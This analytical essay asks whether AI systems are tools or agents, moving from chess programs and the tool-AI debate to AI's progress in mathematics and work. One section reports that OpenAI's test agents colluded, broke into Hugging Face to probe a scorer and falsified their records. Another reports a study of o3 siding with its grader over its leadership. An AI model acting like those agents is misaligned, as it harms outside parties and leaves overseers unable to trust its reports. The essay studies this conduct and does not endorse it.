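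Long before any program could beat a chess champion, philosophers were arguing about whether a chess program has even the goal of checkmate. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considers a player who wants to predict a chess computer's next move. The player could trace the electricity through the circuits, which Dennett calls the physical stance. This would work in principle but take far too long. The player could instead take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, but by 1971 the best programs were too complicated for that, even for the people who had written them. The remaining method, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to assume that the computer has certain goals and information and work out the best move for it.

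The prediction depends on what information the player thinks the machine has. Someone with a weakness for trading knights for bishops might expect the machine to offer such a trade, but only if they think it has information about that weakness.

Dennett argues that attributing beliefs and desires to the computer predicts its moves when no other method does, whatever it is made of and whether or not it is conscious. He does not say that it really has them. A player can refuse to think this way and simply "accept its checkmates". Dennett also calls the machine's rationality "pinched and artificial", because it only plays chess. A successful prediction does not reveal where the machine's goals came from, since it would work just as well if the user had chosen them.

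The philosopher John Searle denied that a machine like Deep Blue thinks. In 1996 he called it "a hunk of junk that somebody's designed" in a New York Times report, which The Spokesman-Review also ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Herbert Simon disagreed in the same article, holding that thinking consists of recognising things and searching selectively. He thought Deep Blue did enough of both to count, although it relied more on brute calculation than he had expected in the 1950s.

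Searle set out his reasons three years later, in a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. He wrote that the real competition was "between Kasparov and a team of engineers and programmers". Kasparov made a similar point in 2010, when he called the machine's success a human achievement by the IBM team.

Searle imagines a man who has never learned chess, alone in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols, he looks up what to do with them, and he passes other symbols back. The symbols stand for positions and moves, and with a good enough rule book he will win games without knowing he is playing chess. Searle thinks a computer running a chess program understands no more than this man does, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who built it. Similarly, according to SIUE's *Searle*, notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville,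 when people say a chess computer wants to take a bishop, the machine has at most a derived kind of wanting that depends on its programmers.

Kurzweil answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man is only one part of the system. He wrote that he understands English even though none of his neurons does. Searle replied that the man has no way of getting from the symbols to what they mean, and neither does the whole computer.

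Searle and Kurzweil were arguing about what goes on inside a machine, not about what it can do. Searle was willing to assume, for the sake of argument, that computers would one day do everything Kurzweil predicted, and he still called them tools. But a machine that understands nothing, in his sense, could manage a company's accounts for a year, or transfer all the money out of them. His argument gives no reason to expect that people will stay in control of what such a machine does.

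In *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007), Dennett gives a good reply to the idea that Deep Blue's programmers were the real competitors. He agrees that they had done much of its analysis in advance, but Kasparov had also benefited from an enormous amount of work by earlier players, coaches and authors. If relying on earlier work means that someone else is really playing, then Kasparov was not really playing either.

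Dennett does find one difference, which is that computers of that time could not judge when to accept a draw. He describes offering a draw, accepting one or resigning as the only decision that connects chess to the real world, where "life is short" and other things matter more. Deep Blue could pursue a win, but only people had reasons for wanting the game to end, so the IBM team had to answer when Kasparov offered a draw in 1996.

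### Could people build only tools?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested keeping even very advanced AI as an analysis engine. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explains why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. The institute expected such an AI to reshape the world according to a built-in goal, and wanted to work out how to give it a goal that suited people. Karnofsky thought this would probably fail. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

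Karnofsky proposed tools as an alternative to agents, and his model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. As Karnofsky describes them, both kinds of program begin by calculating the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given the data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, and the agent executes A. In chess, D is the position, P is the chance of winning and A is a move. The chess program Rybka, one of his examples, can either show the move and the reasons for it or play it.

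Programmers can usually separate calculating an action from executing it, so Karnofsky thought they could leave out the execution. He saw no reason to expect such a program to deceive its user, since it has no instruction to carry out the action it calculates. The tool would still choose means to an end, but it couldn't act on them, and he expected this to remove most of the danger.

Karnofsky also considered the objection that an AI may need to act to collect data. He answered that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more, and that people could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once these had proved safe. Another objection is that somebody might build an agent to gain power before rival teams did. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would ignore the institute's safety theories too, and that the right response would be security measures to stop people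 launching unsafe agents. This may be a good criticism of the institute's plans, but in making it Karnofsky accepts that some people may have strong reasons not to settle for a tool.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered later that year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He does not rule out that an advice-giving system might be the best design. But he argues that building one safely would take much the same skills as building a safe agent, because somebody has to turn the simple English instruction "Just make suggestions" into a program.

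Explaining the suggestions is one of the hard parts. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a more advanced system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, nobody may be able to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted, so people would have to take such answers on trust.

The obvious remedy, making the program prefer plans that people can understand, requires it to predict how people will react to its explanations and to select explanations partly by their effects. If a program scores its reports by what happens after people read them, a misleading report might score best, even though the program takes no action except to display text.

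In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler points out that developers can train an adviser to predict what will follow if a person takes a given action, without rewarding it for getting the person to take it. Developers would reward a chess program of this kind for correctly forecasting the game after White castles, but not for persuading White to castle. Companies that sell advice usually care whether customers follow it, and Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

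The problem of explanation is less serious when people can check the advice easily and safely. A chess player who doubts an engine can enter the next few moves and see what happens, and at worst loses a game. A patient can't test a treatment this way. Karnofsky's proposal therefore works best in fields like chess, where mistakes do little harm and show up quickly.

Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that most software already works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars correct skids without human approval. He argued that people notice the programs that prompt them for input and overlook the far larger number that don't. One exception he mentioned is chess programs that use human advice, but he said such arrangements occur mainly where machines cannot yet do something that people can.

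### Competition and the case for services

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, makes the stronger claim that people will give up tools for agents even if tools are safer. Waiting for a person to approve each step takes time. If human approval takes up half the time a trading firm needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast program could only double the firm's speed.

If an AI system does in one minute a job that takes a person an hour, and somebody then spends five minutes checking the result, the job takes six minutes, which is ten times as fast as the person. Without the check, it would be sixty times as fast. When machines were slow, checking was a small share of the total time, but now it is most of it. Greater capability doesn't by itself make a machine an agent, but it gives the owner a reason to make it one, because letting it act unchecked saves most of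 the remaining time.

Gwern uses computer-assisted chess as an example. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later they mainly chose between the engine's suggestions, and from about 2007, he says, wins came increasingly from the opposing human's mistakes. The tournament records support this trend more than the date, since in 2014 human-machine teams still had a small lead over engines playing alone.

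Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. It will be better wherever actions help, such as when it can choose which data to learn from. A doctor who can order a test will diagnose some patients better than one who sees only the file. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful. The argument also compares only the best systems of each kind, and being more capable does not make an agent worth the added risk. He expects laws and the fear of rare disasters to slow the move from tools to agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

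Gwern also shows that the line between advising and acting is less sharp than Karnofsky made it. Google Maps only recommends routes, but so many drivers follow them that the recommendations change the traffic they are based on. People in some neighbourhoods have blamed Google Maps for worsening congestion.

Drexler expects advanced AI to be a collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. He rejects the assumption that it must be one mind with goals. A translation service might need superhuman knowledge of the world but would use it only to translate. Some services would develop new ones when people asked for them, so the collection could do almost anything. It would include agents as products, but Drexler sees no compelling reason to build a general agent that rewrites itself.

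Drexler argues that competition may lead people to hand over tactical control despite the risks, because speed matters so much in markets and on battlefields. He sees much less reason to hand over strategic decisions, which are slower and have higher stakes, and which leave people time to evaluate advice before they act on it. Gwern therefore largely agrees with him about tactical systems such as trading programs, but disagrees about strategic decisions such as those made by boards of directors. One difficulty for Drexler is that small decisions add up. If someone lets an agent handle a thousand minor purchases and messages, these may settle a larger decision before the person considers it.

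In a later review of his predictions, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his general model fitted the facts quite well, although language models had developed very differently from anything he had expected. Companies had built broadly capable systems that mostly answered questions, and they have since given those systems the means to act.

### Agents that run errands

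Companies now offer AI assistants that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the user's connected accounts. These assistants choose how to reach a goal, act in the world and keep working after the user has turned to something else. They are agents, even when every goal comes from the user. In Karnofsky's terms, they execute actions. A user could ask to approve every purchase, which would make the assistant somewhat more like a tool but lose much of the time it saves.

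Companies sell such assistants, which fits Gwern's prediction about what people want, but this is weak evidence about whether agents stay within what their users intended. A case in which agents went beyond those intentions is better evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises and intended each to work alone. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, to OpenAI for a total of six days.

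Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake, and agents given these began looking for another way to get a passing score. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and over the following days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

The agents also divided up the work. One acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some ran experiments that put their own scores at risk to get information for the rest. They also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found falsified entries, all minor, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

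The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats OpenAI's early account, in which the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They already had a way to produce correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check their method and disqualify them. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never built that check.

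Dennett's method works well here. If we assume that the agents wanted a passing score and held this false belief about the scorer, their days of otherwise pointless effort make sense. OpenAI had designed the system, but knowing the design had not led it to expect the attack. None of this shows that the agents were conscious or had desires in Searle's sense.

METR describes agents that recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned task and joined anyway. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage reproduced in *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, a discussion of METR's findings on the forum LessWrong.

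METR acknowledges weaknesses in its inquiry. The investigators had far more material than they could read and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the relevant activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, although METR says no undisclosed removal affected its main conclusions. One commenter on LessWrong argued that a serious inquiry would need full access and complete editorial independence, like an air-crash investigation. These are good reasons to treat the percentages as estimates, but they don't cast much doubt on the main events, which OpenAI had also reported.

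The case is awkward for Drexler because each agent had a bounded task and was supposed to be isolated from the others, much as he recommends, yet together they carried out a project that none of them had been assigned. Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, though he adds that this depends on the conditions. In July the conditions favoured collusion because many agents faced the same obstacle and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped them all. Drexler's advice to keep tasks separate may still be good, but people have to check that the separation works.

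### Siding with the grader

The agents of July worked hard to satisfy a scorer. Other research suggests this tendency can come from training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

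In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, made two copies of each, and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other described the reverse. The researchers used documents instead of stating these preferences in the instructions because a model might have recognised such a statement as a test and given the answer it thought the testers wanted.

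Each copy then had a task it could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| What the documents describe | Early version of o3 | Late version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

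Both versions broke their promise less often when the leadership preferred finishing the task, the opposite of what a model that sided with the leadership would have done. The effect was much stronger in the late version. That version had broken the promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It mostly stopped once it believed that the grader valued honesty.

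Højmark and colleagues used a second set of tests, on programming style choices such as which quotation marks to use, to largely rule out the possibility that the late version had just absorbed the documents better than the early one. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the same period, so training had made them more responsive to the grader in particular.

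A similar effect appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The researchers compared the ordinary model with a version trained to cheat on tests. Changing what the model believed about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in the version trained to cheat. Training the model to cheat at one thing seems to have made it more attentive to graders generally.

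The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these figures do not describe a product that people used. Højmark and colleagues also say that the trait may depend on the situation, and that a model might track graders when programming but not in ordinary conversation. Their test also cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification. The first might behave well as long as somebody competent is grading it, but the second would have no reason to do so once the graders had lost their power over it.

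Drexler argues in a chapter of his 2019 report that reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents, and that reinforcement learning need not produce such agents. Strictly speaking, this still holds, but the o3 results show that training can push a model toward seeking reward without anyone intending it.

### Whose aims were they?

On one reading of this evidence, AI systems already pursue aims that nobody set. Nobody asked the July agents to attack another company, organise themselves or falsify their records, and some of them recognised that the attack was outside their task. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that would side with a grader against the company's leadership either. People would say a human employee who behaved like this had his own agenda.

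On the other reading, these were badly specified tools, and the people who specified them remain responsible. OpenAI chose the exercises, some of which were impossible, and failed to keep the agents apart. People set the goal of a passing score, and the attack was a means to it. The o3 models sided with the grader because people had trained them on what the grader rewarded. Kasparov could accept all of this, since he already distinguishes choosing subgoals from setting goals, and by that standard the agents had no goals of their own.

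The second reading is right about responsibility, but that doesn't mean the machines were tools. A dog's owner is responsible if it bites somebody, even though the owner didn't choose the bite and nobody thinks of the dog as a tool. People can be fully to blame for what an agent does because they released it without adequate control.

The reading may also be impossible to refute. If anything that results from training counts as something people specified, no machine could have an aim of its own, whatever it did. A more useful version would predict that machines do what people want once people state it clearly. The promise test counts against this for the late version of o3, since the documents stated what the leadership wanted and the model did the opposite. But that version had never received the safety training meant to make a model respect such wishes, and better training might have changed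 the result.

The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence than it first appears that AI systems have aims nobody gave them, because the goal of getting a passing score explains most of what the agents did. It is strong evidence that a system can do serious and unexpected harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it, needing only to choose means, act and persist. To find out whether the agents also had some more general aim, researchers would need to know how they behave when there is no score to win. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to record such incidents and, for the worst of them, to investigate the underlying "motives" and how training produced them.

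Kasparov's claim that humans have a monopoly on evil is compatible with seeing today's systems as either tools or agents, but his advice to concentrate on people with bad intentions fits the evidence less well. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted Hugging Face attacked, so looking for bad actors would not have prevented the attack.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agrees with Kasparov about bad actors. In a video that ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) presented two days after METR published its findings, he worries that individuals or states will use technology meant for curing diseases to do harm. He also worries about what ChessBase's introduction calls "AI going rogue".

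Hassabis is a very strong chess player, and his laboratory built AlphaZero, the program whose style Kasparov admired. Both men expect AI to bring great benefits to medicine. Both have also watched machines surpass people at the game they know best, so their disagreement can't come from one of them having missed what happened in chess. Chess engines did nothing away from the board, so they gave Kasparov no reason to fear them there. Hassabis's company builds general systems that also act outside games, and who controls those systems is still an open question.

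## Would many-sided intelligence keep machine superiority incomplete?

Kelly predicts that no single entity will do everything better than people. This is one version of a common argument that machines will never surpass people completely because intelligence has many dimensions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel more cautiously expect people to keep some strengths as long as machines are built differently from people, even if the machines excel at most of what professors and graduate students take pride in. They think a machine with superhuman strengths and subhuman weaknesses is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual tasks.

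They may be right, but how much it matters depends on what forecasters mean by superintelligence.

### What Good and Bostrom meant

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote both definitions in their case against the linear model, but neither definition needs a single scale. Both compare machines with people one activity at a time, so they describe something close to dominance. Good's is stricter because his machine must surpass people at every intellectual activity, while Bostrom's may fall short in a few domains of interest and in any domain that interests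 nobody.

Bostrom does use something like a scale elsewhere in the book. He expects AI to rise from far below the human level to rough parity and then far beyond it. Parity is hard to define because it depends on how much weight each task gets, whereas being better at every task doesn't depend on the weights. Rejecting the linear model is therefore a good reason to distrust an announcement that AI has reached human level, but not a reason to think that AI can't surpass people in every domain of interest.

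In his most famous argument, Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and he predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. This argument requires even less than his definition, because a machine that surpassed people at designing machines could start the process even if it wrote poor poetry. Whether the process would accelerate depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If intelligence has many dimensions, that could slow the process, since designing machines takes several abilities and a machine that lacked one of them would still need people for that part.

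### Three kinds of complete superiority

"Complete superiority" could mean being better than people at every conceivable task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that no finite entity could achieve every goal in every environment, and Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates another once every computable environment counts. The argument from many dimensions succeeds against this kind of superiority, but neither Good nor Bostrom predicted superiority of this kind.

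Machine superiority could also mean being better at every task people care about, which is a long but limited list. AI models' scores on most benchmarks tend to rise together, so we can't tell from the number of dimensions alone whether one system will lead on every task. Under this definition, Kelly's claim becomes a forecast that depends on evidence about particular tasks.

Machine superiority could also mean being better at enough tasks to win a conflict with people or to replace their work. Deep Blue needed only to be good at chess to beat Kasparov, because the match tested nothing else and his other talents didn't count. A machine in a conflict over money or computer networks would likewise need only the abilities that decide that conflict.

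Real conflicts don't have fixed rules, though, and people might be able to shift a conflict towards what they do better. Kasparov did this within chess in 1996 by steering towards positions where Deep Blue had nothing concrete to calculate. In Go, a blind spot in KataGo let a strong amateur beat it, although it would easily have defeated him in normal play. So a machine that is better at nearly everything can still lose. However, researchers found that blind spot by training another program against KataGo over a great many games, and in a serious conflict people might not get a second attempt. The machine could also try to shift the conflict towards what it does better.

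Replacing human work doesn't require complete superiority either. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that take four hours a week each, and a machine learns to do nine of them better than any person. Somebody still has to do the tenth, but one full-time worker can now do it for ten such jobs. All ten workers stay busy only if customers want ten times as much of the service at its new price. If they want twice as much, eight workers will need other work, even though people are still better at the tenth task.

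### Who asked the questions?

Kasparov expects gaps for a more specific reason. He thinks machines will dominate closed systems such as games, but not open-ended work. Mathematics is hard to place in either category. The rules of proof are fixed, and a computer can check a fully written-out proof, but nobody can say in advance which ideas a proof will need.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked language models because they could not multiply reliably. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.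 Of the 100 most-discussed open problems, djbinder counts 32 that were solved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025.

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model fully solved 63 percent of them and solved special cases of another 27 percent. It had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, and Leech et al. very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

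Only 21 percent of OpenAI's results are counterexamples, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the models were doing what Deep Blue did, searching enormous numbers of cases until they found one that disproved a conjecture. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples make up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

People posed all the problems in djbinder's count, which ranks them by how often papers mention them, so a question had to interest many mathematicians to make the list. Other measures have the same limitation. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracks solutions to problems on existing lists, such as those of David Hilbert and Stephen Smale, and calls this a crude metric. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in August, AI's greatest mathematical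 successes were answers to problems Paul Erdős posed in the last century. Some were ambiguous, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

This supports Kasparov's view that people set the goals. But a machine that asked an excellent new question would score nothing on any of these measures, so they can't show that machines are bad at asking. Models already help judge questions. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compared pairs of problems and ranked them by importance. OpenAI's October results included 90 of the 500. ProofAtlas warns that its ranking is not an expert consensus. Fame is one of the criteria, so the models may partly be repeating what mathematicians already think.

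It also matters which people set the goal. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes a protest from the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson finds this absurd, and imagines G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan who had told him to prove all those bizarre identities. Publishing an open problem does invite anyone to solve it. Still, OpenAI decided to have a model attempt 4,000 of them, and the mathematicians who had posed them had no say.

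Kasparov could reply that mathematics is a closed system, like chess, and that machines were always going to dominate it. That is consistent, but it stretches "closed system" well beyond what the term suggests. Kasparov also doubted that machines could carry knowledge from one field to another. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave in the long run. Sauer found the trick in two of OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions, to problems he thought could hardly be further apart. The model did not invent the trick, but it found a use for it in both problems.

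### Work without a fixed question

Accounting has both closed and open-ended parts. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026), the company Mercor reports giving 12 junior accountants simplified versions of four accounting tasks. They averaged about 37 percent, and the best scored about 90 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while the accountants usually took half an hour to three hours. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had done worse than the average accountant.

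The tasks had clear instructions, which clients don't always give. In one case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a woman who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that she would lose the break if the sale were delayed past August 2027, because she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. A good accountant would have warned her without being asked. Mercor and Surge AI both sell data and tests to AI developers, so they have a commercial interest in which gaps people notice, but their findings are compatible.

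The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is closer to ordinary employment. It tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at that time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Kasparov's distinction doesn't explain such a rapid rise, because freelance work is not a game with fixed rules. But a client had already decided what each project should be, and the human professional's work was still better on most projects.

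Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research. In October 2026, the leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). That same month, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that within six months the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. Kasparov would have predicted this contrast.

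By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the best average to about 82 percent. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. They reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also ranked their own work above better work by people. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index, so the index did not show a difference that an employer would notice.

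Hong and colleagues give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at real jobs. One is that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. These tasks are also easier to train on, since reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. Ease of grading may therefore explain the results better than Kasparov's distinction does. A computer can check a chess result or a formal proof, and an accounting exercise has an answer key, but only an experienced person can tell whether a research article has missed its most interesting finding. If this explanation is right, the boundary of what machines do well will move whenever somebody finds a way to grade another kind of work.

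*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) comes close to testing Kasparov's claim about goals. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his business students had done this in a semester. The model estimated a 20 to 40 percent chance of success, but Mollick stopped before the business started, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Mollick supplied the goal of making money, but the model came up with the newsletter itself, which took more than working out the steps of somebody else's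 plan.

### Will the remaining gaps last?

The best reason to expect lasting gaps is that machines and people acquire their abilities in different ways. Evolution prepared people for some tasks and not others, and training data and methods do the same for AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it highly unlikely that machines will replicate every human capacity, and cite manual dexterity and the reliable interpretation of everyday scenes as tasks that are hard for AI. KataGo supports the general point, since researchers kept finding new weaknesses after its developers had repaired the old ones. But this difference explains only why some gaps exist. It gives no reason to expect that any particular gap will last, or that the remaining gaps will be important.

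Machines' lack of bodies is a more concrete obstacle. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. Good's definition also covers only intellectual activities, so a machine could satisfy it without being able to fold a shirt. People would still have plenty to do alongside such a machine, but they wouldn't necessarily be in charge. Deep Blue couldn't move its own pieces, so one of its builders sat opposite Kasparov and moved them for it.

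Choosing good questions and noticing when an answer is poor may be the most valuable human strengths left. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick complained, but it had not identified any of them on its own. He isn't sure whether the cause was the model's bad taste or his own vague instructions.

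The case that the gaps are closing rests mostly on how quickly models have improved. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about thirteen months, and junior accountants lost their lead on well-defined tasks within eighteen months. General models also made these gains. To test Fable 5.2, Mollick had it turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed, but the model worked out how to control the keyboard from the code of two existing apps and wrote six games for it on the first try.

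Quick progress so far doesn't prove that it will continue, and the hardest part of a job may come last. But anyone who relies on a particular human strength needs a reason to think machines won't acquire it. The fact that intelligence has many dimensions isn't such a reason, because a machine can improve in all of them. A better reason is that judgement is hard to grade, which could keep people ahead for some time. But this is a practical problem, and AI companies have a strong incentive to solve it.

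### What comparative advantage guarantees

If machines became better than people at every task people care about, economists would still expect some trade between the two because of comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Trade depends on how much of one thing each side gives up to produce another. In this invented example, a machine is faster than a person at both kinds of work.

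| | Audits per hour | Letters per hour | Audits given up for each letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Person | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

Suppose a firm has ten hours of a machine's time and ten hours of a person's, and needs 40 letters. If the machine writes the letters, it spends two hours on them and eight on audits. It completes 80 audits and the person completes 10, for a total of 90. If the person spends all ten hours on the letters, the machine can complete 100 audits. The firm is better off giving the letters to the person, even though the machine writes them five times as fast.

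This works only because the machine's lead is uneven. If the machine were exactly ten times as fast at both tasks, it and the person would give up the same amount of the other task for each letter, and it would make no difference who did what. The many dimensions of intelligence help people because a machine is unlikely to have the same lead at everything. Dividing the work can bring gains even if people aren't better at anything.

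But the principle doesn't guarantee a good wage. The person's four letters save the firm twelve minutes of machine time. The firm will therefore pay the person at most $10 an hour if machine time costs $50 an hour, and at most $1 if it falls to $5. At $1 an hour, the person still has a comparative advantage in writing letters but can't live on the wage. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage at some farm jobs after tractors arrived, but farmers got rid of most horses because feeding them cost more than their work was worth.

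The gain from employing a person may also disappear if somebody has to take time to explain the task and correct mistakes, just as a human partner stopped improving the best chess engines. And comparative advantage assumes voluntary exchange, so it doesn't protect people in a conflict, where a machine might gain more by taking what they own than by trading with them.

### Human chess after defeat

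Kasparov (2017), in *There’s No Shame in Losing to a Machine*, wrote that the contest between humans and intelligent machines was ending in chess but only beginning everywhere else. People have therefore lived with the result longest in chess. In late November 2026, India's Gukesh Dommaraju was defending his world title against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. Euronews' *Gen Z grandmasters fight for historic world chess championship crown* (2026) covered the match as international news, although a leading engine would easily beat either player.

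Sindarov led the title match by two wins to none at the halfway point, according to Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026). After four draws, he had won the fifth game thanks to a miscalculation in the endgame. An engine would probably have avoided the mistake, but a match between engines would have been less interesting to most people. Human mistakes help to give a title match a winner, whereas nearly every game is a draw in correspondence chess, where both sides use engines.

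Chess has survived the rise of engines. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, a blog post on Chess.com, reports that the game has more players than at any time in history. Engines may not be the reason, since the post also mentions a hugely popular Netflix series about chess. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford presents chess as a hopeful example for people who fear that AI will take their jobs.

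Chess has lost some things, though. *Our Deep Blue Obsolescence*, an essay in Persuasion, recalls that the best part of tournaments in the 1990s and 2000s came after the games, when the players argued about what they should have done and anyone watching could join in. Stronger players got more deference, but a beginner was free to suggest a move. People can still have the argument, but they know that anyone with a phone can get a better answer from an engine in seconds.

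The chess grandmaster Judit Polgár and Ernő Rubik, who invented the Rubik's Cube, argue in *How can humans prosper in the AI era?* (2026) that people risk losing the experience of thinking, failing and discovering things for themselves. A machine can solve the cube faster, but it can't have that experience for somebody else. This is a reason for people to keep doing difficult things, whatever machines can do, though it doesn't imply that anyone will pay them for it.

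Mathematicians are worse off than chess players in this respect. As djbinder points out, Go professionals can still compete with each other after AlphaGo, but a theorem stays proved once a person or a machine has proved it. Mathematicians could hold contests without computers, as school pupils do at the Olympiad, but research also aims at new results. Aaronson sees a role for mathematicians in understanding the new ideas, because people who understood all 372 papers could use them for other things, some of practical value. He adds that this assumes people don't leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

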